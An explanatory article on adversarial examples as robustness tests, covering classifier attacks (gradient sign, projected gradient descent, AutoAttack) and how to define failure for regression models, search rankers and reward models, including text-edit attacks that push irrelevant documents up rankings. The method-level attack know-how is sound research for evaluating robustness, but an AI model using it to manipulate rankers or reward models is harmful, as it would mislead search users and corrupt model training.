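# Adversarial examples as a robustness test for ranking, scoring and regression models

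## How adversarial examples measure a classifier's robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model's output wrong. In the usual example, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that had labeled the photograph correctly now gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep networks in 2013, and other researchers soon reproduced it in many kinds of models.

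Adversarial examples are a security problem, but they can also measure a classifier's robustness. An ordinary test set measures how often a model is right on unmodified inputs (its clean performance). An adversarial test measures how often the model stays right when someone has searched for the worst case near each input. The two figures can differ widely. For example, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, includes an ordinarily trained network whose accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images is 94.78% without an attack and 0.00% under attack. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck.

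Researchers developed the method on classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, and most of its vocabulary comes from that work.

### The rules of the test

A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples for an input x that the classifier correctly puts in class c. An input z is an adversarial example for x if the top-scoring class for z is not c, z is a legitimate input (its pixel values stay in the permitted range), and the distance from x to z is at most ε. The difference between z and x is the perturbation, and ε is the budget, the largest perturbation the tester allows.

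The size of a perturbation depends on how distance is defined. The ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice for images, measures the largest change to any single feature. Under this norm, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance. The ℓ0 norm counts how many features changed, regardless of how much, so turning one black pixel white is a minimal change under ℓ0 even though it is the largest possible change under ℓ∞.

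The budget and the norm are part of the threat model, which specifies what an attacker can change, what they know and what they want. (Croce and Hein use the term only for the set of permitted inputs.) The attacker may want any wrong label or one particular label. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs. An attacker without access to the gradients can query the model many times and keep the changes that help. They can also build adversarial examples on a different network and try them on the target. This transfer works surprisingly often because models with different architectures tend to misclassify the same altered inputs.

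Within a threat model, the search for an adversarial example takes one of two standard forms, which Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, derive from the same starting point. Write δ for the perturbation and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse:

- Largest loss within a budget: maximise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Smallest change that flips the label: minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the classifier giving x + δ a different class.

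For each input, the fixed-budget search gives a yes or no on whether the label changes at one value of ε, and it can return a perturbation that raises the loss without changing the label. The smallest-change search gives a distance for each input, though that distance may be so large that anyone would notice the alteration. The label can change within the budget if and only if the smallest label-changing perturbation is no larger than ε, so an exact solution to either search would show whether it can. For deep networks, however, attackers have only approximate solutions.

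### A linear classifier by hand

Linear classifiers are simple enough that we can calculate an attack's effect exactly. Suppose one has 100 features, each with a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and gives one label if the total is above a boundary and the other if it is below. Suppose also that an input scores 0.5 above the boundary and an attacker may change each feature by up to 0.06.

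Lowering every feature with a positive weight and raising every feature with a negative weight reduces the score the most within the budget. Each feature then lowers the score by 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006. A hundred of them lower it by 0.6, which puts the score 0.1 below the boundary and flips the label. For the smallest-change problem, the score falls by 10 for every unit of budget (100 × 0.1), so a change of 0.5/10 = 0.05 per feature brings the input exactly to the boundary, and any larger change flips the label.

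Now suppose the attacker changes every feature by the same 0.06 but picks each sign by coin toss. Most of the contributions cancel, so the score typically shifts by 0.006 × √100 = 0.06, a tenth of the worst case, and is as likely to rise as to fall. The label would flip only if at least 92 of the 100 signs pushed the score toward the other label, which has a probability of less than one in a billion billion. A tester who added random noise to this input would conclude that the classifier was extremely stable.

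Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the general version in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n features, an average weight size of m and a budget of ε per feature, the attacker can shift the score by ε × m × n. The shift grows in proportion to n even though the budget per feature stays fixed. With 10,000 features in place of 100, changing each by 0.0006 would move the score by 0.6. Images have thousands of pixel values or more, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

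Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the same arithmetic explains adversarial examples in deep networks, which designers build out of nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. The attack they derived from this explanation works, but later experiments cast doubt on the explanation itself. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to compute exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to another along a line through input space. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. In the experiments they lay on different pieces, and the network was considerably more non-linear in the attack direction than in random directions.

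### From one gradient step to many

To attack a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, because the network has no single list of weights that gives the worst direction. The gradient has one number per feature, which is how fast the loss rises as that feature increases. The attacker can compute it with backpropagation, the procedure developers use in training, which takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

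The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses that gradient once. The attacker runs the input through the network, computes the loss against the correct label, takes the gradient of that loss with respect to the input, discards everything except the sign of each entry, and moves every feature by the full budget in the direction of its sign:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

For a linear model, this method makes exactly the worst-case move from the worked example. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Changes of that size are visible, but each pixel of these digits means little more than "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read them easily. For deep networks the method only approximates the worst case, but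 a network they trained on all ten digits still got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its errors.

They also tried to make that kind of network more robust. When they trained it on random noise of the same size, it still misclassified 86% to 90% of the gradient-sign images, about what one would expect from the coin-toss calculation. When they trained it on adversarial examples, a procedure known as adversarial training, the error rate fell to 17.9%.

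One step has an obvious weakness. The gradient describes the loss close to the original input, and by the time the attacker has moved the full budget away, the slope may be quite different. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a multi-step version, projected gradient descent, the standard attack. It goes as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
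2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project back into the permitted region. Under the ℓ∞ norm this just means that any feature more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, and if there is time, start again from another random point.

On CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8 (out of 255) and steps of size 2. Twenty such steps could move a pixel 40 levels from its original value, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the budget.

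Nothing guarantees that this finds the worst perturbation, because the loss surface of a deep network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues looked into how much that matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different places but at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also trained networks against the attack, choosing the parameters that keep the loss low on the worst perturbation found for each training image. The results for their CIFAR-10 network, all at the same budget, show how far a robustness figure depends on the attack behind it:

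| Attack | Network that supplied the gradients | Accuracy of the tested network |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| Gradient sign, one step | The tested network | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | The tested network | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | The tested network | 45.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | A copy trained on unaltered images only | 86.0% |

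A tester who ran only the attack in the last row would have reported a nearly invulnerable model. The same network loses another ten points when the number of steps rises from one to twenty and the permitted perturbation stays the same. Search effort (how many steps or candidates an attack may try) is a separate setting from the perturbation budget, so a report of robustness needs to give both.

### Robust accuracy, AutoAttack and RobustBench

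Each percentage in the table's attack rows is a robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which the attack finds no adversarial example within the budget. Some researchers instead report the attack success rate, the share of tested inputs on which the attack produces a failure. If the tester counts only inputs that the model labels correctly before the attack, Mądry and colleagues' 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy give an attack success rate of about 47.5%.

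Either way, the measurement can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack may have missed one that a better search would find. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the real figure.

A weak attack therefore makes a classifier look more robust than it is, and Croce and Hein found two reasons why projected gradient descent can be unintentionally weak. The first is its fixed step size, which strongly affects the result and which testers often choose badly. The second is the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. When that probability is almost exactly 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attacker has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a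 large constant is enough to cause this, even though it changes none of the labels. On one published CIFAR-10 model, the gradient was zero for nearly every pixel value, and dividing the scores by a constant before the attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size automatically. The step starts at twice the budget and halves when progress stalls, and the search then resumes from the best point so far. One of the two uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss they designed, which is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, divided by another gap between high scores so that rescaling the scores doesn't change the loss. The third attack, FAB, is a white-box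 search for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that uses no gradients and is allowed 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10% for 13 models, and several of those defences had only seemed robust. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

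RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, and also records a "best known" robust accuracy when someone has built a stronger attack for a particular model. In April 2026, its top-ranked model for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks this network first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead gives 75.28% as the top result, for a modified version of the network called MeanSparse. That is MeanSparse's score under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the modification reduced it to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second.

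The leaderboard lists the model of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04%, and the best model in late 2020 was at 65.87%. Defences have improved, but the best known one still fails on about a quarter of a small, much-studied set of images. Robust models also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones and found that the robust models averaged 87.5% on unaltered images, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from robust models using older designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, they were 7.6 points less accurate on average.

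### Why labels suit the method

Labels are discrete, so a tester doesn't have to decide how large an error counts as a failure. If the correct answer is "horse", any other label is wrong. Each correctly classified input also has a margin, its distance from the nearest point where the label changes (0.05 per feature in the linear example). An attacker has to move the input at least that far to change the label, which makes the margin a natural measure of robustness. A model is robust at an input if the margin there is larger than the budget.

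All of this assumes that the perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, but this assumption can fail when strong attacks target strong models. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the altered images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label to people; one "horse," for example, no longer looked like a horse. They also projected that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with larger networks and more data, about the limit this estimate implies. Some of the errors counted on the leaderboard therefore come from attacks that changed what the image shows.

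Many models output numbers or rankings instead of labels. A regression model returns one or more real numbers, such as a steering angle or tomorrow's temperature. A ranker, the core of a search engine, takes a query and a set of candidate documents or images and returns them in order, usually by scoring each one and sorting. A reward model takes a question and a language model's answer and returns a score for the answer, which developers use to train the language model or to choose among its answers. Attackers can use gradients to perturb the inputs of all these models, just as they do with a classifier. But these models have no natural margin, as Balda and colleagues point out for regression. If a steering angle moves from 4.0 to 4.1 degrees, the tester has to decide whether that change is large enough to count as a failure.

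## Defining failure when the output is a number or an order

There are several reasonable ways to define failure for a steering angle or a list of search results, and the same model can pass under one definition and fail under another.

The model's output is f(x) on an unaltered input and f(x + δ) after the perturbation δ. All the definitions assume that the perturbation does not change the correct answer.

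### Failure in a number

The simplest definition needs no threshold. The tester looks for the largest shift that any perturbation within the budget can cause:

largest shift = max |f(x + δ) − f(x)| subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Balda and colleagues design their regression attacks to shift the output as far as possible, because in regression the shift is itself the damage, whereas a classifier's scores can move a long way without changing the label. The result is in the output's own units (say, "the forecast can move by 3.2 degrees"), so readers can compare it with whatever limit matters to them. If the model returns many numbers, such as a color for every pixel, the tester has to combine the shifts into one figure, usually the ℓ2 distance. This distance can be the same for a small shift everywhere and a large shift in one place. For example, it is the same when 10,000 outputs each move by 0.01 as when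 one output moves by 1.

To get a yes or no for each input, the tester adds a tolerance τ, the largest change that is still acceptable. The attack succeeds if

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| > τ

Researchers have used this inequality both to cause failures and to rule them out. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, generate foggy versions of road scenes to mislead models that predict a steering angle. Their threshold is the smallest deviation the tester wants to produce. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, want to prove that no perturbation of a given size moves the output beyond an "acceptable distance", so their threshold is the largest deviation a user will accept.

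A tolerance gives a regression model something like a margin, but an artificial one. The earlier linear model with 100 weights of ±0.1 becomes a regression model if its total is the output instead of being compared with a boundary. A budget of 0.06 per feature then moves the total by 0.6 at every input, because a linear model responds to a perturbation in the same way everywhere. The attack succeeds on 100% of inputs with a tolerance of 0.5 and on none with a tolerance of 0.7. The model and the attack are the same in both cases, so the success rate reflects the tester's choice of τ more than it reflects the model.

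The tolerance therefore has to depend on how the output is used. Basing it on the model's own error, for instance by setting τ to twice the usual error, favors less accurate models. If one temperature model is typically off by 1 degree and another by 3, the tolerances would be 2 and 6 degrees, and an attack that moves both forecasts by 4 degrees would count as a failure only for the more accurate model. A single tolerance may not suit every output of one model either. If a road crew spreads salt whenever the forecast is below freezing, a 2-degree drop matters when it takes the forecast from 1 degree to −1, but not when it takes it from 24 to 22.

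### Direction and starting point

Often only one direction is dangerous. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, attacked models that estimate a driver's drowsiness from electrical brain signals. An attacker who lowers the estimate for a drowsy driver may cause an accident, while one who raises the estimate for an alert driver causes an unnecessary break. For such cases the tester can define failure as a push past a target in one direction:

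f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) + t for an upward push, or f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) − t for a downward one

Meng and colleagues tested upward pushes, with t = 0.2, and noted that the output could equally be pushed down. Although the formulas are symmetrical, a model may respond differently in each direction. An estimate already close to the top of its range, for example, has much more room to fall than to rise. A success rate for upward pushes is therefore weak evidence about the downward push that worried them in the driving example.

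The tester also has to choose where to measure the shift from. All the formulas so far use the model's own output on the clean input. Balda and colleagues' general formula instead uses the true answer, y, and maximizes the distance between y and f(x + δ). But y is often unknown, as with the right colors for an old black-and-white photograph. Autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, are an exception because the right output is the input. When y is unknown, Balda and colleagues assume that the model's clean output is close to it. Their earlier paper, *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018), measured the shift from the clean output.

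Measuring an attack's success from the true value can give quite different results from measuring it from the model's clean output. Meng and colleagues state the attacker's goal relative to the truth, f(x + δ) ≥ y + t, but count successes relative to the clean output. If success is measured from the truth and the target is 0.2, an attacker needs to add only 0.05 when the model overestimates drowsiness by 0.15, but 0.35 when it underestimates by the same amount. Errors of this size were normal for their models, whose root mean squared error on clean data ranged from 0.13 to 0.24. Measuring from the truth gives the total error a user would face under attack, but the clean output is usually the better starting point for a robustness test because it separates the effect of the perturbation from the model's ordinary mistakes.

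Even "the model's own output" can be ambiguous when the model is smoothed, meaning that it averages a base model's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. Earlier guarantees bounded how far the smoothed output could be from the base model's output. Zhang and Frank instead measure from the smoothed model's prediction on the clean input, which is the number the user would have received without the attack.

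### Why a score shift doesn't settle a ranking

How far a candidate's score moves doesn't by itself show whether its rank changed. A tester could still treat most rankers and reward models as regression models and report only the score change, because they compute a number for each candidate.

Suppose a ranker gives five documents the scores 3.00, 2.95, 2.90, 2.85 and 2.80, and an attacker lowers the first score by 0.3. That document now has 2.70 and drops to last place. If the scores were instead 3.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0, the same reduction would leave it in first place.

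Multiplying every score by ten makes every score shift ten times as large but leaves every rank the same. The first list becomes 30.0, 29.5, 29.0, 28.5 and 28.0, and the attack now lowers the top score by 3, which still moves that document to last place. A tester who compared two rankers by score shift could therefore find one ten times more fragile than the other, even though both return identical results.

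Unlike a regression model, a ranking has margins. The top document in the first list loses its place if its score falls by more than 0.05, and the top document in the second list loses its place if its score falls by more than 1.0. But these margins depend on the competing items. If someone adds a document with a score of 2.9 to the second list, the top document's margin shrinks from 1.0 to 0.1, though neither the document nor the model has changed. A robustness figure for a ranker is therefore only meaningful together with the candidate lists used to measure it.

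### A worse item outscores a better one

Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, made this difference precise. They represent each document, together with the query, as a list of features. They first carried over the smallest-change definition from classifiers by looking for the smallest change that raises a document's score at all. For a linear ranker, there is no smallest change, since an arbitrarily small nudge to one feature with a nonzero weight is enough. By this definition every linear ranker has a robustness of zero, which confirms that a score on its own has no margin. (A ranker built from decision trees can do better, because its score moves in steps and some small changes leave it where it was.)

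They then defined robustness for a pair. Let d₁ be a document that scores at least as high as d₂. The pairwise robustness is the smallest change v that puts d₂ ahead:

min ‖v‖ subject to f(d₂ + v) > f(d₁)

For a linear ranker and the ℓ2 norm, the smallest change that lifts d₂ above d₁ is the gap between their scores divided by the length of the weight vector. Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies both the gap and the length by ten, so the result stays the same, as it should. Goren and colleagues also proved that, for linear rankers, the required change is at most very slightly larger than the distance between the two documents, because the attacker can always turn d₂ into a copy of d₁ and then improve it very slightly.

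This definition ignores which document is better. If two pages answer a query equally well, swapping them does no harm, yet it counts as much as any other swap. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) instead count an attack as successful when an irrelevant passage outscores a relevant one or, for a reward model, when the worse of two answers outscores the better one. Such an inversion is probably the closest equivalent to a changed label for a scoring model. It requires no tolerance for score changes, and it means the same thing for models whose scores run on different scales. However, it requires data showing which item is better, and pairs that the model orders wrongly before the attack count as errors in its clean performance.

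In their experiments, Tamber and colleagues use three different criteria for success, depending on the attack and the model:

- For edits to an irrelevant passage, the passage has to rank first. Inserting the query into an irrelevant passage has to meet the same standard.
- For edits to the worse of two answers, the answer has to outscore the better one.
- For an unrelated sentence inserted into a relevant passage or a good answer, any increase in the score is enough.

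Ranking first is a stricter requirement than a single inversion, since the passage must beat every competitor. The any-increase criterion, which sets the tolerance to zero, is much looser. It is reasonable because stray text makes a passage worse, so the score should not go up. But a scorer that didn't react to stray sentences, apart from tiny random changes in score, would count as failing about half the time. A 50% success rate under this criterion is therefore not comparable with 50% for reaching first place.

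### How far an item moves

An inversion is a yes-or-no event. Rank displacement, the number of positions an item moves, also measures how bad the change is. In the list of close scores, the top document moved four places.

The number of places gained can mislead, because positions are not equally valuable. A page that climbs nine places from 60th to 51st gains hardly any readers, but one that climbs a single place from 11th to 10th may move onto the first page of results. Researchers have rescaled the number in different ways. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) divides an item's rank by the length of the list. The survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a measure that divides the gain by the item's original rank. If a document moves from 97th to 3rd, it gains 94% of the list when there are 100 candidates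 and 9.4% when there are 1,000, but the survey's measure gives about 97% in both cases.

*Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (2021) uses two measures of change for a whole list. Top Change covers only the first result. The Kendall tau distance (unrelated to the tolerance τ) is based on discordant pairs, which are pairs of documents whose order differs between the old and new lists. Five documents form ten pairs, and moving the first document to last place makes four of them discordant. Swapping the top two documents makes one pair discordant, and so does swapping the bottom two, but only the swap at the top changes the first result.

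Raising an item's rank and lowering it are separate tests. A dishonest seller may want to promote their own product or demote a competitor's. Zhou and colleagues ran both attacks on a model that ranks images by their similarity to a query image. The images were handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. The table gives the attacked image's average position in the list for one query, where 0% is the top and 100% is the bottom.

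| Budget (ℓ∞) | Image the attacker wants to raise | Image the attacker wants to lower |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50% | 2.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.6% | 3.4% |
| 0.03 | 33.4% | 6.3% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 15.4% |
| 0.3 | 2.1% | 93.9% |

At a budget of 0.1, the raised images gained about 37 percentage points and the lowered ones lost only 13. At 0.3, the lowered images fell by about 92 points, almost to the bottom. These results show that a tester can't infer the effect in one direction from the effect in the other. They don't show which direction is easier in general, because the starting positions differ.

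The difference grows when the attacker wants the same result for ten queries at once. At a budget of 0.3, the raised images reached only 17.9% on average, while the lowered ones still fell to 92.9%. This is probably because the model ranks images by their distance from the query. An image has to be close to all ten queries to rise for each of them, but it can sink just by being far from everything.

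### How good the top results are

People who run search engines usually care more about whether the first results are good than about one document's position. Two common measures are precision at K, which is the share of the first K results that are relevant, and NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which also accounts for their order. NDCG adds up the relevance of the first K results, each divided by log₂(rank + 1), so the first five positions have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. It then divides the sum by the highest total any ordering could reach, so a perfect list scores 1.

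Suppose only the top document in the five-score example is relevant. When the attack moves it to last place, NDCG over the five results falls from 1 to 0.39 and precision at 1 falls from 1 to 0. Precision at 5 stays at 0.2 because the document is still among the five.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Information Retrieval*, a tutorial at the search-research conference SIGIR, define adversarial robustness through such a measure. Let R(D) be the average quality of the top K results over all the queries in a test set D, and let D′ be the same test set after the tester has added the adversarial documents. The ranker is robust if

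|R(D) − R(D′)| ≤ τ

where τ is now the largest acceptable change in average quality. The definition concentrates on the part of the list that people read, and it connects robustness to the figure by which developers already judge their rankers.

Because this definition averages over queries, it can miss large losses on a few of them. With 1,000 queries and a tolerance of 0.01, the relevant document could fall from first place to fifth on 16 queries, lowering NDCG from 1 to 0.39 on each, and the ranker would still count as robust. Gains on some queries can also cancel losses on others, since the formula takes the absolute value only after averaging.

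A badly displaced item can leave ranking metrics unchanged. Suppose a ranker correctly puts a query's only two relevant documents first and second, and an attacker then moves a scam page from 97th place to third. Everyone who reads as far as the third result now sees the scam. But NDCG over the first ten results is still 1 and precision at 10 is still 0.2, because neither relevant document has moved and the scam page counts the same as the irrelevant page that was third before.

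A stricter definition covers this case. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) defines a ranker as certified top-K robust on a list if no permitted set of word substitutions can move a document from below rank K into the top K. This applies to each list separately and to every permitted perturbation, including those an attack failed to find. *RobustMask* (2025) uses the same definition. But it does not cover a document that climbs from tenth to first when K is 10, or an attacker who edits a good page to push it out of the top results.

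### Matching the definition to the use

The definitions differ in what the tester has to supply and in whether the result depends on the scale of the scores:

| Failure | What the tester supplies, besides the budget | Effect of multiplying all outputs by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Largest shift | Nothing | Ten times larger |
| Shift beyond a tolerance | τ | More failures, unless τ grows too |
| Push past a target | A target and a direction | More failures, unless the target grows too |
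| Inversion | Competing items, and which item is better | None |
| Rank displacement | Competing items and a direction | None |
| Drop in top-K quality | Competing items, relevance labels, K and τ | None |
| Entry into the top K | Competing items and K | None |

The right definition of failure depends on how the output is used, so one model may need more than one definition. If a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of several answers, only the order matters, and the failure to look for is an inversion at the top of the ranking. If the developer also uses the model to train a language model by reinforcement learning, the size of the reward affects the training too, so a large score shift can do harm even when the order stays the same.

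What counts as failure for an automatic grader depends on how the school uses the scores. If it ranks students by score, the order matters. If it sets a pass mark of 60, the score effectively becomes a pass/fail label, and the distance from 60 is a natural margin. A 5-point drop can fail a student who had 61 but not one who had 95.

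## Choosing input changes that leave the right answer known

An attack reveals an error only if the tester knows what the model should have output for the altered input. Ordinary test inputs usually come with a recorded right answer, but altered inputs don't, so testers generally reuse the original answer and assume that the change was too small to affect it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this "label propagation". Whether the assumption holds depends on the kind of change and the task.

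### Numerical noise

Bounded-noise tests rely on every input within distance ε of x having the same right answer as x, but distance is a poor guide to meaning. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows two alterations of a goldfinch photograph with the same ℓ2 size, one that replaces the bird with a pineapple and one that adds random noise people can't see. Any ℓ2 budget that permits the noise also permits the pineapple. Conversely, shifting a whole image by one pixel is barely visible, but as Gilmer and colleagues point out, for most images it is a large change under any of the usual norms.

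For any image x, a perfect distance measure would put every image with the same label closer to x than any image with a different label. Anyone with such a measure could classify a new image by copying the label of the nearest labeled example. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification task, as Tramèr and colleagues prove.

For regression models, the assumption that the right answer stays the same is rarely exactly true, because the right answer is a number that usually changes with the input. Suppose the true relation is y = 2x and x rises by 0.1, so the right answer rises by 0.2. Take two models that were both correct before the change. The first model's output rises by 0.25, so it is now wrong by 0.05. The second model's output doesn't change, so it is wrong by 0.2. A tester who measured only the shift from the clean output, with a tolerance of 0.1, would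 fail the first model and pass the second, even though the first is more accurate.

If g(x) is the right answer for input x, the error in a model's response to the perturbation is

|[f(x + δ) − f(x)] − [g(x + δ) − g(x)]|

The tester needs to know how g changes to use this formula, but knowing only a limit on the change is still useful. If the right answer can move by at most B within the budget and the model's output moves by more than B, the size of that move is wrong by at least the difference. In the example, B is 0.2, so a shift of 0.25 is wrong by at least 0.05. A shift smaller than B doesn't show whether the model responded correctly.

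The cause of the change matters as well. Suppose x is a thermometer reading. If the room really warmed by 0.1, the calculation above applies. If someone tampered with the reading and the room stayed as it was, the right answer hasn't moved, so the first model is wrong by 0.25 and the second is correct. Both models receive the same number in either case, so only the tester can say which case the test represents. (Weather forecasting is a difficult version of the first case, because a real change in today's conditions also changes tomorrow's weather.)

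### Edits to text

Text has no equivalent of an invisible change, since a reader who compares two versions can always find the difference. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) therefore separate four conditions that an edit might have to meet: it keeps the meaning, keeps the grammar correct, changes few characters, and doesn't look like tampering. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the right answer, but not always. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. The same problem arises in practice with automatic graders when spelling counts toward the mark, because a typo should then lower the score.

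The common kinds of edit rest on different assumptions:

- **Character edits** assume that readers will mentally correct the misspelling. This fails when the typo produces another real word ("now" becomes "not") or changes a number.
- **Word swaps** assume that the new word is a synonym in that sentence. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examines four widely used methods and finds that a large fraction of their replacements are ungrammatical or change the meaning. One cause is that methods using WordNet, a database of synonyms, ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses.
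- **Paraphrases** keep the meaning by definition, but the software that writes them may not. If it drops "in adults" from a sentence about a drug's safety, the result reads well and makes a different claim.
- **Inserted sentences** leave the original text intact, so the assumption is that the addition doesn't make the text better or worse in a way that would justify the new score.

Insertion is especially tricky for rankers. Adding a sentence that answers the query is a good way to raise a document's rank, but the document should then rank higher. (Deletion has the reverse problem, since removing the query's words from a page may make it less relevant.) Khosrojerdi, Bigdeli and colleagues, in *Datasets for Supervised Adversarial Attacks on Neural Rankers*, try to rule out inserted answers by requiring "indirect relevance". A language model writes a sentence on the query's topic that must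 not answer the query, explicitly or implicitly. The sentence must also fit the document and improve its rank. However, their two measures of text quality cover only fluency and acceptability as English, so a fluent sentence that did answer the query would score well on both.

### Mixing words, phrases and sentences

Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, combine several kinds of edit in one attack. Their attacker sees only the rank positions that the target returns, and may change up to 25 words of a document to raise its rank for a query. The attack works as follows:

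1. Train a substitute ranker that imitates the target, so that gradients are available.
2. Use those gradients to mark the places in the document where a change would affect the score most, and label each as a word, a phrase (2 to 5 words) or a sentence (6 to 10 words).
3. Generate a replacement for each place with an existing attack for that type of edit.
4. Choose replacements one at a time until the 25 words run out.

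Two neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning, make the choices in steps 2 and 4. If an edit lowers the substitute's score for the document, the reward is −1. Otherwise, the reward is the rise in score divided by the number of words changed, plus 0.2 times the sum of two ratings from ChatGPT. These ratings, each from 0 to 1, measure the new document's fluency and its similarity to the original.

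The table gives results against a ranker trained to imitate ChatGPT's rankings. The rank figures are for documents that started at the bottom of the top 100. For the last two columns, five people judged 32 documents per attack, drawn from a mixture of starting positions.

| Attack | Average places gained | Reached the top ten | Judged not attacked | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90% | 4.57 |
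| Word swaps | 50.2 | 6.7% | 53% | 3.21 |
| Phrase swaps | 45.9 | 5.9% | 62% | 3.30 |
| Sentence replacement | 54.3 | 14.9% | 58% | 3.42 |
| Sentence insertion | 63.2 | 21.8% | 79% | 3.75 |
| Mixed | 85.0 | 34.3% | 87% | 3.90 |

When Liu and colleagues limited their method to one type of edit per document instead of mixing types, the average gain fell to 62.6 places. The mixed attack also produced the most natural text, largely because of the ChatGPT ratings. Without those ratings, people judged only 58% of the documents to be unattacked.

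But the judges assessed whether the documents looked natural, not whether they were still as irrelevant to the query as before. Twenty-five new words chosen to raise a ranker's score could make a page more relevant, so part of the rise would be correct. The similarity rating gives limited protection because it is only one term in the reward sum. Losing all similarity lowers an edit's reward by at most 0.2, which a large enough rise in score can outweigh.

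### What the automatic checks miss

Most text attacks use an embedding model to check that an edit preserves meaning. The model turns a word or passage into a list of numbers, and the attack accepts the edit if the old and new lists point in nearly the same direction. This is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are identical. Embedding models learn largely from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites often appear in the same contexts, so a word and its opposite can have similar embeddings. Some attacks therefore use word embeddings adjusted to push synonyms together and opposites apart.

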